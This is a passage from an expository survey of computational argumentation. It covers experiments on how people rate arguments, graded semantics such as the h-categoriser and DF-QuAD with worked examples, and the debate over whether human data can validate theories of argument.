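| Undecided | often "can't say how", but in under half of cases | all three answers, good reasons most often |

In the first debate, the expected answers for strong and weak opinions made up 55 to 72 per cent of the total, depending on the sample. Links that participants could not classify followed no clear pattern in that debate. In the core sample, they came about equally often from statements that participants believed, disbelieved and were undecided about. In the second debate, most such links came from statements that participants were undecided about, as expected from the models.

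The researchers' test statistics correspond to a Cramér's V of roughly 0.28 in the first debate and 0.2 in the second, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The strength of a reason was therefore related to the strength of the opinion to some extent, though less so in the second, more technical debate. The tests treated every answer as independent, although each person gave dozens, so the very small p-values exaggerate the certainty of the association.

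Participants also fairly often judged statements they strongly disagreed with to be good reasons, which is hard to reconcile with models in which a rejected argument's attack fails. They may have judged how good a reason the statement would be if it were true. Someone can be sure that the vaccine does not cause flu and still think that, if it did, this would be a good reason not to give it to healthy staff. Polberg and Hunter suggest representing belief in a relation separately from belief in the argument it comes from.

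The association could also arise because some people prefer strong answers, choosing both "strongly disagree" and "good reason" where others would choose something milder. The analysis combined everyone's answers, so it cannot rule this out. If this is the explanation, the association reflects how people use scales, and the levels still lack independent confirmation.

### The few who changed their minds

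Most of the statements were new to most participants, but opinions barely changed. In the first debate, 30 of the 40 participants (75 per cent) disagreed with A at every step, and seven (17.5 per cent) agreed with it throughout. The four people who did not agree with B disagreed with it at every step. In the core sample, 69 per cent disagreed with A throughout, 25 per cent agreed with it throughout, and 87.5 per cent agreed with B throughout. Opinions changed a little more in the second debate, where seven of the 40 participants switched at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being undecided about B2 (the vaccine is safe), and four did so about A2 (it is not safe for children).

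Polberg and Hunter conclude that giving people new and correct information does not necessarily change their beliefs. The data support this, but most of the stability in beliefs was not resistance to correction. Someone who agreed with B from the start had no reason to change sides when D and F replied to the objections to it. Many of these people also kept agreeing with B when the false statements C and E appeared. The better evidence comes from the seven who agreed with A throughout, despite both replies, though some of them may have taken A to mean only that nobody should force staff to have the shots, which neither D nor F contradicts.

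Smaller shifts within agreement or disagreement are hard to interpret. Polberg and Hunter's tests found significant changes mainly in ratings of B in the first debate. The test statistics are so large that at least 34 of the 40 people must have changed their rating of B between each step and the next, nearly all in the same direction, with the direction reversing each time. These reversals match the order of objections and replies, but the tests also show ratings of B and E moving in the same direction when F appeared, even though F attacks E and defends B. Polberg and Hunter do not explain this pattern, which seems more likely to come from an error in the data or analysis than from a shared reaction to the arguments.

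Two people changed sides about A, both when C (a mask is enough) appeared. One had disagreed with both A and B, and thought the debate was about whether to require the vaccine. C convinced him that doctors did not need it, and no later reply changed his mind. The other had agreed with both A and B, but he disagreed with C and from then on disagreed with A too. A poor argument for A seems to have made him trust A less. An attack graph cannot represent this, because C helps A in the graph by attacking B, and rejecting C only removes that help.

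Polberg and Hunter discuss five readers of the second debate. Two went from agreeing with B2 to disagreeing with it without changing their view of A2, although the two statements contradict each other. One reversed his position on both statements. Another went from disagreeing with A2 to being undecided about it, and the last went from being undecided about B2 to disagreeing with it.

Most of these five were swayed by statements the researchers counted as incorrect: that the vaccine contains mercury compounds (C2), that it is therefore unsafe (D2) and that it contains thimerosal (G2). The correction in H2, that the makers removed thimerosal from the children's vaccine over 15 years ago, often did not change their minds. Some could not check it. Others took it as an admission that thimerosal had been too dangerous for children, which would give them another reason to distrust the vaccine.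 Polberg and Hunter note that thimerosal was removed mainly because of public distrust, not evidence of harm.

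## Graded semantics and what they predict

A theory with three labels cannot explain why a person rates one accepted argument higher than another, and the epistemic postulates only limit which ratings may go together. Graded semantics make finer distinctions by using the graph to give each argument a numerical strength, a place in a ranking or a level of defence, depending on the theory, and none of these is a degree of belief.

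### A number for each argument

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed a formula in 2001 that researchers now call the h-categoriser. If $Att(a)$ is the set of arguments that attack $a$, the strength of $a$ is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{b \in Att(a)} s(b)}.$$

An argument without attackers has strength 1, because the sum is then 0. In Ralph's case, the calculation runs as follows:

- A alone: $s(A) = 1$.
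- B attacks A: $s(B) = 1$, so $s(A) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5$.
- C attacks B: $s(C) = 1$ and $s(B) = 0.5$, so $s(A) = 1/(1 + 0.5) \approx 0.667$.

*Graduality in Argumentation* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2011) applies the formula to chains of any length. A fourth argument that attacks C lowers A's value to 0.6, a fifth raises it to 0.625, and the value settles near 0.618 as the chain grows. The farther an argument is from A, the less it affects A's value. Under Dung's semantics, each new argument at the end of the chain reverses A's label, however long the chain is.

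These strengths depend only on the graph, so they are the same for everyone who sees the same attacks, whereas belief also depends on what a person knows. The strengths also do not behave like probabilities. The two arguments about Nixon attack each other, so each has the strength $s = 1/(1 + s)$, which is again about 0.618. Together they add up to 1.24, but the probabilities that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not must add up to 1.

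### Rankings and levels of defence

A ranking-based semantics only orders arguments. In Ralph's case, the h-categoriser ranks C first, A second and B last, and other formulas can produce the same ranking from different numbers. The ranking does not show how close A is to C. A person could disbelieve all three arguments and still agree with the ranking.

Grossi and Modgil (2018), in *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*, keep Dung's sets of accepted arguments but make the conditions for entering them stricter or looser. Dung requires at least one counterattack on every attacker, and a stricter version of grounded semantics requires at least two. Arguments that pass the stricter version rank above those that pass only the ordinary one.

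Their example is a criminal case. The suspect is presumed innocent, and the argument that he is guilty depends on his having had both an opportunity and a motive. An alibi attacks the claim of opportunity, which is enough for Dung's semantics to accept the presumption of innocence. Adding an argument against the motive doesn't change the label. The stricter version accepts the presumption only if there are arguments against both the opportunity and the motive.

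In Ralph's case, the stricter version accepts C because nothing attacks it, but does not accept A because only one argument attacks B. It would accept A if A stood alone. Graded defence thus ranks an unattacked A above one that is attacked and defended, without assigning a strength to either. The levels depend on the number of arguments, not on confidence in them, so two weak replies count as much as two excellent ones.

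### Adding support and starting strengths

The h-categoriser does not represent support, and it gives all arguments the same strength before any attack. A quantitative bipolar framework adds a support relation and gives each argument $a$ a starting strength $\beta(a)$ between 0 and 1. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model as two of the most popular semantics for such frameworks.

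DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues proposed in 2016, first combines the attackers into one force and the supporters into another:

$$v_{att}(a) = 1 - \prod_{b \in Att(a)} (1 - s(b)), \qquad v_{sup}(a) = 1 - \prod_{b \in Sup(a)} (1 - s(b)).$$

A force is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. The larger force then moves the argument down towards 0 or up towards 1. This is equivalent to the version in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026):

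$$s(a) = \begin{cases} \beta(a) - \beta(a)\,(v_{att}(a) - v_{sup}(a)) & \text{if } v_{att}(a) \geq v_{sup}(a), \\ \beta(a) + (1 - \beta(a))\,(v_{sup}(a) - v_{att}(a)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose every argument in Ralph's case starts at 0.5. With no attackers, A stays at 0.5. When B attacks A, A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If C then attacks B, B falls to 0.25 in the same way, and A rises to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

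The Sunday newspaper on the doorstep had no effect in Dung's framework, but here it raises A. It supports A with a force of 0.5, and the remaining attack has a force of 0.25. The difference is 0.25, so A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If somebody had mentioned the newspaper before C answered B, attack and support would have cancelled out and A would have returned to 0.5.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) allows an argument's starting strength to represent either its credence or its importance. These can differ a great deal, since a reader may be certain that today is Sunday and think it unimportant.

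### Why partial recovery fits so many formulas

In Dubai, confidence in A fell when B appeared and recovered only partly after C. Both formulas reproduce this pattern, and so does the quadratic energy model, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' and converts a difference of size $z$ into a force of $z^2/(1 + z^2)$. In the table, all starting strengths for DF-QuAD and quadratic energy are 0.5.

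| | A alone | A attacked | A defended | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 33% |
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Quadratic energy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.431 | 31% |
| Mean rating in Dubai (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 63% |

DF-QuAD comes closest, but this is weak evidence for it because its starting strengths can easily be chosen to fit the data. If all three arguments start at the same strength $x$, the share regained is exactly $x$, so a starting strength of 0.63 would match the Dubai figure. If each argument has its own starting strength, DF-QuAD has three adjustable numbers to fit three mean ratings, and it can match them perfectly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.70, and starting strengths of 0.82 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.63 for C produce them.

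The shares also assume that equal steps on the rating scale correspond to equal steps in strength. Nobody has shown this. Without that assumption, the data show only that A is rated lowest when attacked, higher when defended and highest when alone. Every formula in the table gives that order, as does graded defence.

A fairer test would measure the starting strengths separately. Another group in Rahwan and colleagues' study rated B 5.1 on its own and 4.1 together with C. With these ratings converted to the scale from 0 to 1, DF-QuAD predicts ratings for A of about 2.6 after the attack and 3.4 after the defence, far below the observed 4.0 and 5.2. This comparison is rough because participants rated the conclusions, not the arguments, but it shows that the formula can fail when its starting strengths are measured separately instead of chosen to fit the ratings.

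### Where graded semantics disagree

Graded semantics differ on whether many weak attackers outweigh a single strong one. The h-categoriser adds up the attackers' strengths, while the max-based semantics uses only the strength of the strongest attacker. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) contrasts the max-based semantics with the card-based semantics, which gives priority to the number of attackers.

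*Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (2022) gives an example about tomatoes that are a week and a half old. One argument is that they may have gone rotten because of their age. Two arguments attack it. The first is that tomatoes last longer in the fridge, and the second is that a friend ate one this morning and it tasted fine. A fourth argument, that this friend is bad at tasting whether food is rotten, attacks the second. The h-categoriser, adapted to allow starting strengths, ranks the argument from age below the friend's taste test because the argument from age has two attackers and the taste test has one, while the max-based semantics ranks the argument from age higher.

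Additional arguments can also have no effect under DF-QuAD. If one attacker and one supporter both have strength 1, they cancel out, and adding a second attacker of strength 1 changes nothing. The quadratic energy model would lower the argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.25. *Argumentation for Common Ground* describes this difference by calling only the quadratic energy model strictly monotonic.

Void precedence, the principle that an unattacked argument always ranks above an attacked one, is more widely shared. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that all six ranking-based semantics in a 2016 comparison satisfy it, but that two groups of researchers have challenged it for separate reasons. It can fail when arguments start at different strengths. Under DF-QuAD, an argument that starts at 0.9 and has an attacker of strength 0.5 ends at 0.45, which is still above an unattacked argument that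 starts and stays at 0.3.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex describe a further choice about how to treat attackers that are themselves attacked. In what they call the local approach, such an attacker still weakens its target somewhat, while in the global approach it counts in the target's favour because the attack on it defends the target. Suppose one argument has two attackers, one of which is itself attacked, and a second argument has a single unattacked attacker. The local approach ranks the second argument higher because it has fewer attackers, and the global approach ranks the first higher because it has a defence.

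### What the h-categoriser gives for the earlier debates

This choice affects the verdict on the flu debate about hospital staff. By the end, B (the shots would be good for staff) has two attackers, C and E, and each of them has been answered. A (staff do not need the shots) has only B as its attacker. The h-categoriser is a local formula, so the two answered objections still weigh on B:

| Step | Strength of A | Strength of B | Dung's labels (A, B) |
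|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | out, in |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | in, out |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.667 | out, in |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.4 | in, out |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | out, in |

At the last step, the h-categoriser ranks A above B, although B has an answer to every objection. DF-QuAD does the same if all arguments start at 0.5. Most readers preferred B. The max-based semantics also ranks B higher there, but this is hardly evidence in its favour, since most readers preferred B at every step, whatever the graph looked like. DF-QuAD could also account for their opinions if B started with a high strength and A with a low one, but the starting strengths would then explain more than the formula.

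The h-categoriser does better on the buried treasure example. Lisa, Mila and Neil, who accuse one another in a ring, each have a strength of 0.62. Olivia, who has three accusers, has 0.35, and Peter, whom only Olivia accuses, has 0.74. These strengths agree with the CF2 verdicts on all five people. In the ring of six, John has 0.69 and Ivan has 0.45. The 27 students who departed from grounded semantics also put John ahead of Ivan, but CF2 does not.

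Cramer and Guillaume did not include a graded semantics in their comparison, so nobody has tested this systematically on their data. A test would need cut-offs for turning strengths into labels. Accepting everything above 0.65 and rejecting everything up to 0.5 would work for both rings and for Ralph's three arguments, but it would fail on a chain of four, where Dung's semantics reject A even though its strength is 0.6.

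### Testing the principles on students

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested principles instead of particular formulas. The participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation theory. All of them completed a short tutorial with three examples and then answered control questions about which of three graphs matched a text. They then did 16 tasks, in each of which they read two to four arguments and rated the strength of each from 1 ("very weak") to 4 ("very strong"). Fifty-seven students also saw the arguments as a graph, and 41 saw only the text.

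The table shows the average percentage of tasks, or pairs of tasks, in which the ratings satisfied each principle.

| Principle | Requirement | Text only | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments does not change the order of the others | 73.1 | 88.8 |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in equivalent positions in a graph are equally strong | 71.5 | 91.4 |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape give the same order, whatever their content | 24.9 | 63.5 |
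| Void precedence | Every unattacked argument is stronger than every attacked one | 47.3 | 73.0 |
| Maximality | Every unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 38.8 | 57.2 |

Independence and the two kinds of anonymity don't test whether strength comes in degrees. Dung's labels satisfy them in these simple graphs, and so would a student who gave every argument a 3. But the low figure for anonymity between tasks shows how much content matters when people see only text. In one example, two historians contradict each other and both contradict a man called Roger. In another, two detectives contradict each other and both contradict the son of a murder suspect. The graphs have the same shape, but people may trust historians, detectives and sons to different degrees.

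Maximality failed most clearly in a task about tennis:

- A: John thinks each match should end after one player wins three sets.
- B: Pierre thinks it should end after two.
- C: Gerhard claims that players will be too tired if all tournaments use three sets.
- D: Ichiro says that the players' association should give more money to young players, since sponsors have too much influence.

Arguments A and B attack each other, C attacks A, and D is unconnected to the rest. Only 12 per cent of students without the graph and 21 per cent of those with it gave both C and D the highest rating. Vesic and colleagues suggest that maximality, which gives every unattacked argument the highest rating, is too strong, because a student may have her own reasons to doubt D even if no argument attacks it. They propose giving arguments starting strengths to allow for this.

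The same task is a useful test of void precedence, on which the theories disagree. C defeats B's only attacker, so Dung's semantics accept both B and C, whereas void precedence requires C to be stronger than B. In a version without D, 59 per cent of students who saw only the text rated C above both A and B, as did 88 per cent of those who saw the graph. Random ratings would produce this result 22 per cent of the time. With D present, 42 and 68 per cent respectively rated both C and D above A and B.

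This seems to favour graded semantics over labels, but C is also the only one of the first three arguments that gives a reason, while John and Pierre only state opinions. A student who ignored the attacks could rate C highest just because it gives a reason. Students who saw the graph may also have taken an arrow pointing at an argument as a cue to rate it lower. Among the students who saw the graph, those who complied with one principle tended to comply with the others, and those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers complied more often. This is consistent with people working out a rule, but it doesn't show that they would use it in an ordinary discussion.

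### Larger studies and a harder principle

The graph did not help when Petrović and colleagues showed it to participants without a tutorial. The researchers had expected it to increase compliance, especially for the arguments about natural and laboratory-produced water, where a preference for natural things might mislead people. Participants spent an average of only 100 seconds on the whole study. A technical error also left the four groups very uneven, ranging from 116 to 400 people.

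Content did affect compliance with void precedence. Participants rated C lower in the water version than in the weather version (3.67 against 4.14 out of 5 without the graph) and B slightly higher (3.32 against 3.16). Petrović and colleagues report a 71 per cent decrease in compliance, but this is a decrease in the odds of complying. The share of people who complied fell much less.

The low compliance with simple reinstatement in this study is a problem for both Dung's semantics and graded semantics, because Petrović and colleagues counted either predicted pattern as correct. Dung's labels make A and C equally strong and B weaker, while the h-categoriser ranks C highest, then A, then B. On average, all four groups rated C highest, then B, then A. A may have come last because it gave no reason, but in a graph without starting strengths, the missing reason doesn't affect A's strength.

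*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two studies, the second of which tested more principles, including simple reinstatement. Graphs again improved compliance with the first study's principles, at least in part, but not with the new ones. A brief tutorial helped with several principles, and drawing a graph helped people who were not shown one. Simple reinstatement remained difficult, and the researchers suspect that participants understand defence very differently from the way researchers do.

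If people comply more after a few minutes of instruction, their ratings partly measure how well they have learnt the researchers' notation. This matters more for predicting what untrained readers will think than for teaching a method of evaluating arguments.

The experiments in Belgrade and the one by Petrović and colleagues used only attacks, so they do not test DF-QuAD or other semantics for quantitative bipolar frameworks. One obstacle to such a test is measuring each argument's starting strength. According to *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025), people often struggle to give an exact value, and when they see several arguments at once, they may confuse an argument's starting strength with its strength after the other arguments have affected it. If participants report this final strength and researchers enter it as the starting strength, the formula counts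 every attack twice.

Other evidence is indirect. In Rosenfeld and Kraus's study, a strength computed from attacks and supports helped predict which arguments people chose in the questionnaire, though less than relevance did. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) applies gradual semantics to ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. It calls the choice of starting strengths critical but little explored. Persuasion on a forum also depends on tone and on who is willing to be persuaded, so it is only a rough test of a formula for strength.

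### How to tell degrees from noisy labels

A three-label account can explain intermediate averages if people apply Dung's rules but make mistakes or interpret the arguments as forming different graphs. In one important case, this explanation predicts the same averages as DF-QuAD.

Suppose readers follow Dung's rules perfectly but ignore any argument they don't find credible, and each reader has an even chance of finding each of Ralph's three arguments credible. There are eight equally likely combinations. A reader accepts A in three of them, when she finds only A credible, A and C, or all three. The probability that she accepts A is therefore 0.375, which is also the DF-QuAD strength of the defended A.

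This is not a coincidence. When there is no support, the DF-QuAD formula reduces to

$$s(a) = \beta(a) \prod_{b \in Att(a)} (1 - s(b)).$$

We can also read $\beta(a)$ as the probability that a reader finds $a$ credible. She accepts $a$ if she finds it credible and accepts none of its attackers. If the graph has no cycles and no argument attacks more than one other, these events are independent, so the product is the probability that she accepts $a$. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) distinguishes probabilistic from quantitative bipolar frameworks by how they calculate acceptance, but in this case both calculations give the same number.

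Average ratings therefore cannot decide between the two theories, however many people take part, but individual ratings could. The degree theory predicts that most people will rate A slightly lower when it is defended than when it stands alone, while the label theory predicts that some people will rate it much lower and the rest will rate it the same. Each participant would have to judge many puzzles of the same form, because the same person may also choose different labels on different occasions.

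The island stories would suit such an experiment. The accusations run one way, and since all the islanders make the same kind of statement, researchers could rotate the names through the positions in the graph. No position would then have the better argument. One islander, the target, could face no accuser, a single accuser whom nobody answers, or between one and three accusers whom somebody else discredits in turn. The theories predict the following for the target, with starting strengths of 0.5 for DF-QuAD:

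| Accusers of the target | Dung's label | h-categoriser | Max-based | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | in | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One, unanswered | out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One, discredited | in | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| Two, both discredited | in | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.281 |
| Three, all discredited | in | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.211 |

After each puzzle, participants would rate the target, label every islander as trustworthy, untrustworthy or undecided, and mark the accusations they had noticed. Researchers could look only at answers from people who noticed every accusation, rejected every discredited accuser and accepted the target. If these people use only the three labels and their ratings vary only at random, the number of discredited accusers should not affect their ratings. Under the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD, ratings should fall with each additional discredited accuser. Longer puzzles might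 make people less confident because there is more to read, so the shorter ones would need to be padded to the same length with unconnected accusations.

Comparing a target that has one unanswered accuser with a target that has three discredited accusers would be especially informative. The h-categoriser and this version of DF-QuAD give the second target less strength. If people also trusted the second target less, even though they recognised that all three of its accusers had been discredited, neither Dung's labels nor the max-based semantics could explain it.

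## Whether experiments on people can validate a theory of argument

If the island experiment showed that people trust a target less after three discredited accusers have spoken against him, that would count against Dung's labels as a description of how people judge arguments. Researchers disagree about whether it would also count against the labels as a rule for how people ought to judge them.

### The case for experiments

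Rahwan and colleagues argued for experiments when they published the Dubai studies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have chosen acceptance semantics by relying on their intuitions about examples.
2. These intuitions conflict.
3. Data on how people actually reason can complement these intuitions.
4. Researchers should therefore use such data when they choose among semantics.

The history of the field supports the claim about intuition. Baroni, Giacomin and Guida designed CF2 semantics because they thought preferred semantics handled odd-length rings badly, and Caminada designed semi-stable semantics for graphs that have no stable extension. Rahwan and colleagues call this the example-based approach. This approach is weak because another researcher can often find an example with the same graph in which the new rule seems wrong, as Horty did for floating reinstatement.

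A principle-based approach compares semantics by general requirements instead. One requirement, directionality, is that an argument's label depends only on the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain. Stable semantics violates it. Suppose the Republican argument about Nixon also attacks a statement that refutes itself. A stable extension can't contain that statement and must attack everything it leaves out, so it must include the Republican argument, the only other argument that attacks the statement. Stable semantics therefore accepts the Republican argument, although the self-refuting statement has no bearing on whether Nixon was a pacifist. Principles like directionality apply to every graph, but Rahwan and colleagues point out that they still come from researchers' intuitions about correct reasoning.

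The third step leaves open how much weight the data should have. A stronger version of the case would treat behaviour as better evidence than the intuitions of a few experts. *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (Pelletier and Elio, 1997) provides some support for this version. Default reasoning means drawing conclusions that normally hold but may have exceptions, such as the conclusion that Ralph goes fishing on Sundays. Pelletier and Elio note that AI researchers justify their theories of default reasoning by pointing to human skill at it, but then don't use data about that skill. According to Rahwan and colleagues, Pelletier and Elio also held that what people do defines default reasoning. If so, a theory has no other standard to meet, and experiments are the most direct evidence available.

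Prakken, the main critic of this approach, agrees that experts' judgments are poor evidence because long exposure to formal systems biases them. But he thinks ordinary people's judgments are not much better. Their answers often show that they have misunderstood the pattern of reasoning, and teaching them the pattern gives them the same bias as the experts.

Even the weaker version is incomplete. As Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object, Rahwan and colleagues did not explain when a mismatch should lead researchers to change the semantics and when people should change how they argue. The same problem arose in earlier work on default reasoning, which began with Elio and Pelletier's *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993). A later study, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, found that people chain defaults together to at least a limited extent,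 as the formal theories assume. But their answers did not fit the theories' predictions about negative information or about more specific information taking priority, as when "penguins do not fly" overrides "birds fly". We cannot tell from these results alone whether the people or the theories were wrong.

### Building the graph from rules

In 2020, Prakken asked what would make an abstract theory a good account of how people or machines should argue. He proposed theory-based validation, in which researchers show that the abstract theory correctly summarises more concrete systems of reasoning already justified on other grounds. Dung did this for his own theory in 1995 when he showed that default logic, two semantics for logic programming and a system by the philosopher John Pollock were all forms of it.

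Prakken's main example is ASPIC+, a system he helped to develop. It constructs arguments from facts and rules, and then works out which of them attack each other. For Ralph's case, the facts are that today is a Sunday, that it is Mother's Day and that it is a leap year. The rules could be:

- $r_1$: On Sundays, Ralph normally goes fishing.
- $r_2$: On Mother's Day, he normally visits his parents.
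- $r_3$: If he visits his parents, he normally does not go fishing.
- $r_4$: In leap years, his parents are normally away.
- $r_5$: If his parents are away, $r_2$ does not apply.

Chaining the rules gives the three familiar arguments:

$$\begin{aligned} A&: \text{Sunday} \Rightarrow \text{fishing} \\ B&: \text{Mother's Day} \Rightarrow \text{visit} \Rightarrow \text{no fishing} \\ C&: \text{leap year} \Rightarrow \text{parents away} \Rightarrow r_2 \text{ does not apply} \end{aligned}$$

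A and B attack each other because their conclusions are contradictory. C undercuts the first step of B, and nothing attacks C. So C is in, B is out and A is in, as before. But the arrows now follow from the rules, which also explain why B does not attack C back. If C had instead concluded that Ralph does not visit his parents, the first step of B would have attacked C in return, and A would no longer belong to every preferred extension.

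Prakken and de Winter show what can go wrong when researchers draw a graph directly from an example. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had described three friends discussing a hike. Tom wants to go, and Ben objects that the clouds mean rain. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan answers that the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so the day will be cloudy but dry. If the discussion is drawn as a chain of attacks, Dan's argument indirectly counts against the hike, although he concludes that they can go. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex took this as evidence that attacks alone are not enough, and their bipolar framework accepts the hike.

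Prakken and de Winter rebuilt the example in ASPIC+ without needing a separate support relation between arguments. In their version, Dan's argument no longer indirectly defeated the case for the hike. The hike was accepted credulously but not sceptically, which seems right, since the friends have not settled whether the day will be sunny, rainy, or cloudy and dry.

### Which kinds of support have this backing

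Prakken thinks that Dung's theory has a great deal of theory-based support, but that the standard semantics for bipolar frameworks have much less. He relies mainly on a 2018 study in which Andrea Cohen and colleagues looked for four kinds of support between arguments in ASPIC+. An argument can support another by being part of it, reaching the same conclusion, establishing one of its premises, or reaching the same conclusion as one of its intermediate steps. For each kind, they added the attacks that a bipolar semantics derives from support and checked whether these matched the attacks already in ASPIC+.

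They tested three bipolar semantics and found a full match only for necessary support, which corresponds to the relation between a part of an argument and the whole. Under necessary support, nobody can accept the supported argument without accepting the supporting one. In Ralph's case, the step from Mother's Day to the visit is part of B, so whatever defeats that step also defeats B. Prakken had already proved a similar result in 2014.

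Other kinds of support fit neither the deductive nor the necessary reading, as the newspaper on Ralph's doorstep shows. The argument that it is the Sunday edition, so today is Sunday, establishes a premise of A. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts this argument must accept A, so anything that attacks A also attacks the argument about the newspaper. Since B attacks A, B would count against today being Sunday, but a visit to Ralph's parents is no evidence about the day of the week. On the necessary reading, finding out that the newspaper was a week old would count as an attack on A, even though A already has as a premise that today is Sunday.

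Prakken says that these semantics have not yet been validated, not that they are wrong. ASPIC+ need not be the only good system, although Prakken had earlier defended it as a representative test because several other systems are special cases of it. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* later connected bipolar frameworks to another structured system, assumption-based argumentation. This is the kind of backing Prakken wanted, but it uses a new semantics, so it does not validate the standard ones.

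Theory-based validation has two limits. First, the more concrete system it relies on also needs justifying. Prakken acknowledges this and points to the systems that ASPIC+ can reproduce and to its applications. Second, intuition still has a role, since Prakken allows careful appeals to it at this more concrete level.

The other limit is that Prakken's reasoning may not show which of the semantics compared in the experiments to use. Dung matched default logic to stable extensions, and the two semantics for logic programming to stable and grounded extensions. ASPIC+ builds a graph to which one can apply either grounded or preferred semantics. A researcher who accepts all of Prakken's reasoning therefore still doesn't know whether Ralph should go fishing when his parents are in either Portugal or Norway.

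### What the flu experiment could establish

Polberg and Hunter concluded that their data on the flu debates supported bipolar frameworks. Prakken asks what these frameworks are needed for. If the purpose is to say how people should argue, he sees no way to infer that directly from what the participants did.

He therefore considers a weaker interpretation, which he calls quasi-empirical validation. A theory can set standards that people often fail to meet, but it should use concepts that come naturally to them, because otherwise they cannot apply it. Evidence that people think in terms of support would then be relevant even if they often misjudged which arguments support which.

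Prakken argues that the experiment is inconclusive even on this interpretation. It compared frameworks that have support with frameworks that have only attacks, so it could show at most that those with support are more natural. It left out systems like ASPIC+, in which support connects premises to conclusions inside an argument. Participants also had to treat both bare claims and complete arguments as single units. For example, "Hospital staff do not need flu shots" is a bare claim, while the reply about their exposure to the virus has a premise and a conclusion.

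Polberg and Hunter's best reply is that they were not trying to establish a norm. They say they aimed to inform the design of formalisms that model how participants think about arguments in a dialogue, and they call their results indicative. Dialogue systems relied heavily on graphs with only attacks, so it was useful to show that such graphs misrepresent many readers, whatever the best replacement is. They also criticise the usual ways of defending a new framework, by connecting it to an existing formalism or by showing that it is new and technically correct. A framework can pass both tests and still fail in a real conversation.

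This reply answers the objection about norms but not the one about the missing alternative. The data can be evidence against a model that has only attacks without showing that support is a relation between arguments. Polberg and Hunter could say that a persuasion program has to respond to whole statements and so can treat them as units. They would then need to show that a model that treats statements as units predicts people's opinions at least as well as one that separates premises from conclusions.

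### When most people are wrong

A well-known error in reasoning about probability is a useful test for both sides. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

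Someone who makes this mistake can lose money on bets. Suppose a reader pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and sells for 40 pence a ticket worth £1 if she is a bank teller. The reader is 20 pence down after the two trades. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the reader loses another pound. Otherwise, neither ticket pays. The reader loses at least 20 pence in every case, however many other people would make the same trades.

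Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite people's frequent errors with probabilities to argue that researchers cannot simply adjust a norm to fit behaviour. They also note that background information can affect such results. Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer could be correct. As with the reinstatement data, researchers must first find out how participants understood the problem.

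This example refutes the view that a theory should follow the majority, but it does less damage to the more modest view of Rahwan and colleagues. The popular answer about Linda can be independently proved wrong, but no similar proof shows that grounded or preferred semantics is wrong about Ralph's parents. The right answer about them depends on whether they might be at home after all. The graph doesn't include that information, so a survey about one story cannot establish the right rule for every story with the same graph.

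People may also be better at default reasoning than at probability. Ford (2005) quotes the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who contrast people's very poor performance in deductive reasoning with their apparent ease in commonsense reasoning. She also quotes Pelletier and Elio, who say that AI researchers introduced formal systems for default reasoning because ordinary people are so good at it. This is awkward for Prakken, because if default logic is credible partly because people are good at default reasoning, evidence about how well they do it also bears on theories justified by appeal to default logic. If most people rejected an inference that default logic permits, and nobody could show that they were making a mistake, this would be some reason to doubt the logic.

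Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues give an example closer to argumentation. Under the principle that fewer attackers are better, a speaker can weaken an argument by raising silly objections that others easily refute. With the h-categoriser, an argument with ten attackers, each defeated by one unattacked reply, has a strength of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

An argument with a single unanswered attacker has a strength of 0.5. Even if experiments showed that people's confidence falls this way, they would not justify a rule that rewards speakers for raising many bad objections.

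### Standards, predictions and interfaces

A program that predicts how an audience will react should account for the effect of the ten silly objections, but a judge who wants to reach the right conclusion should resist it. The same formula could therefore predict reactions well and still be a bad standard for judging arguments, and the two uses need different evidence.

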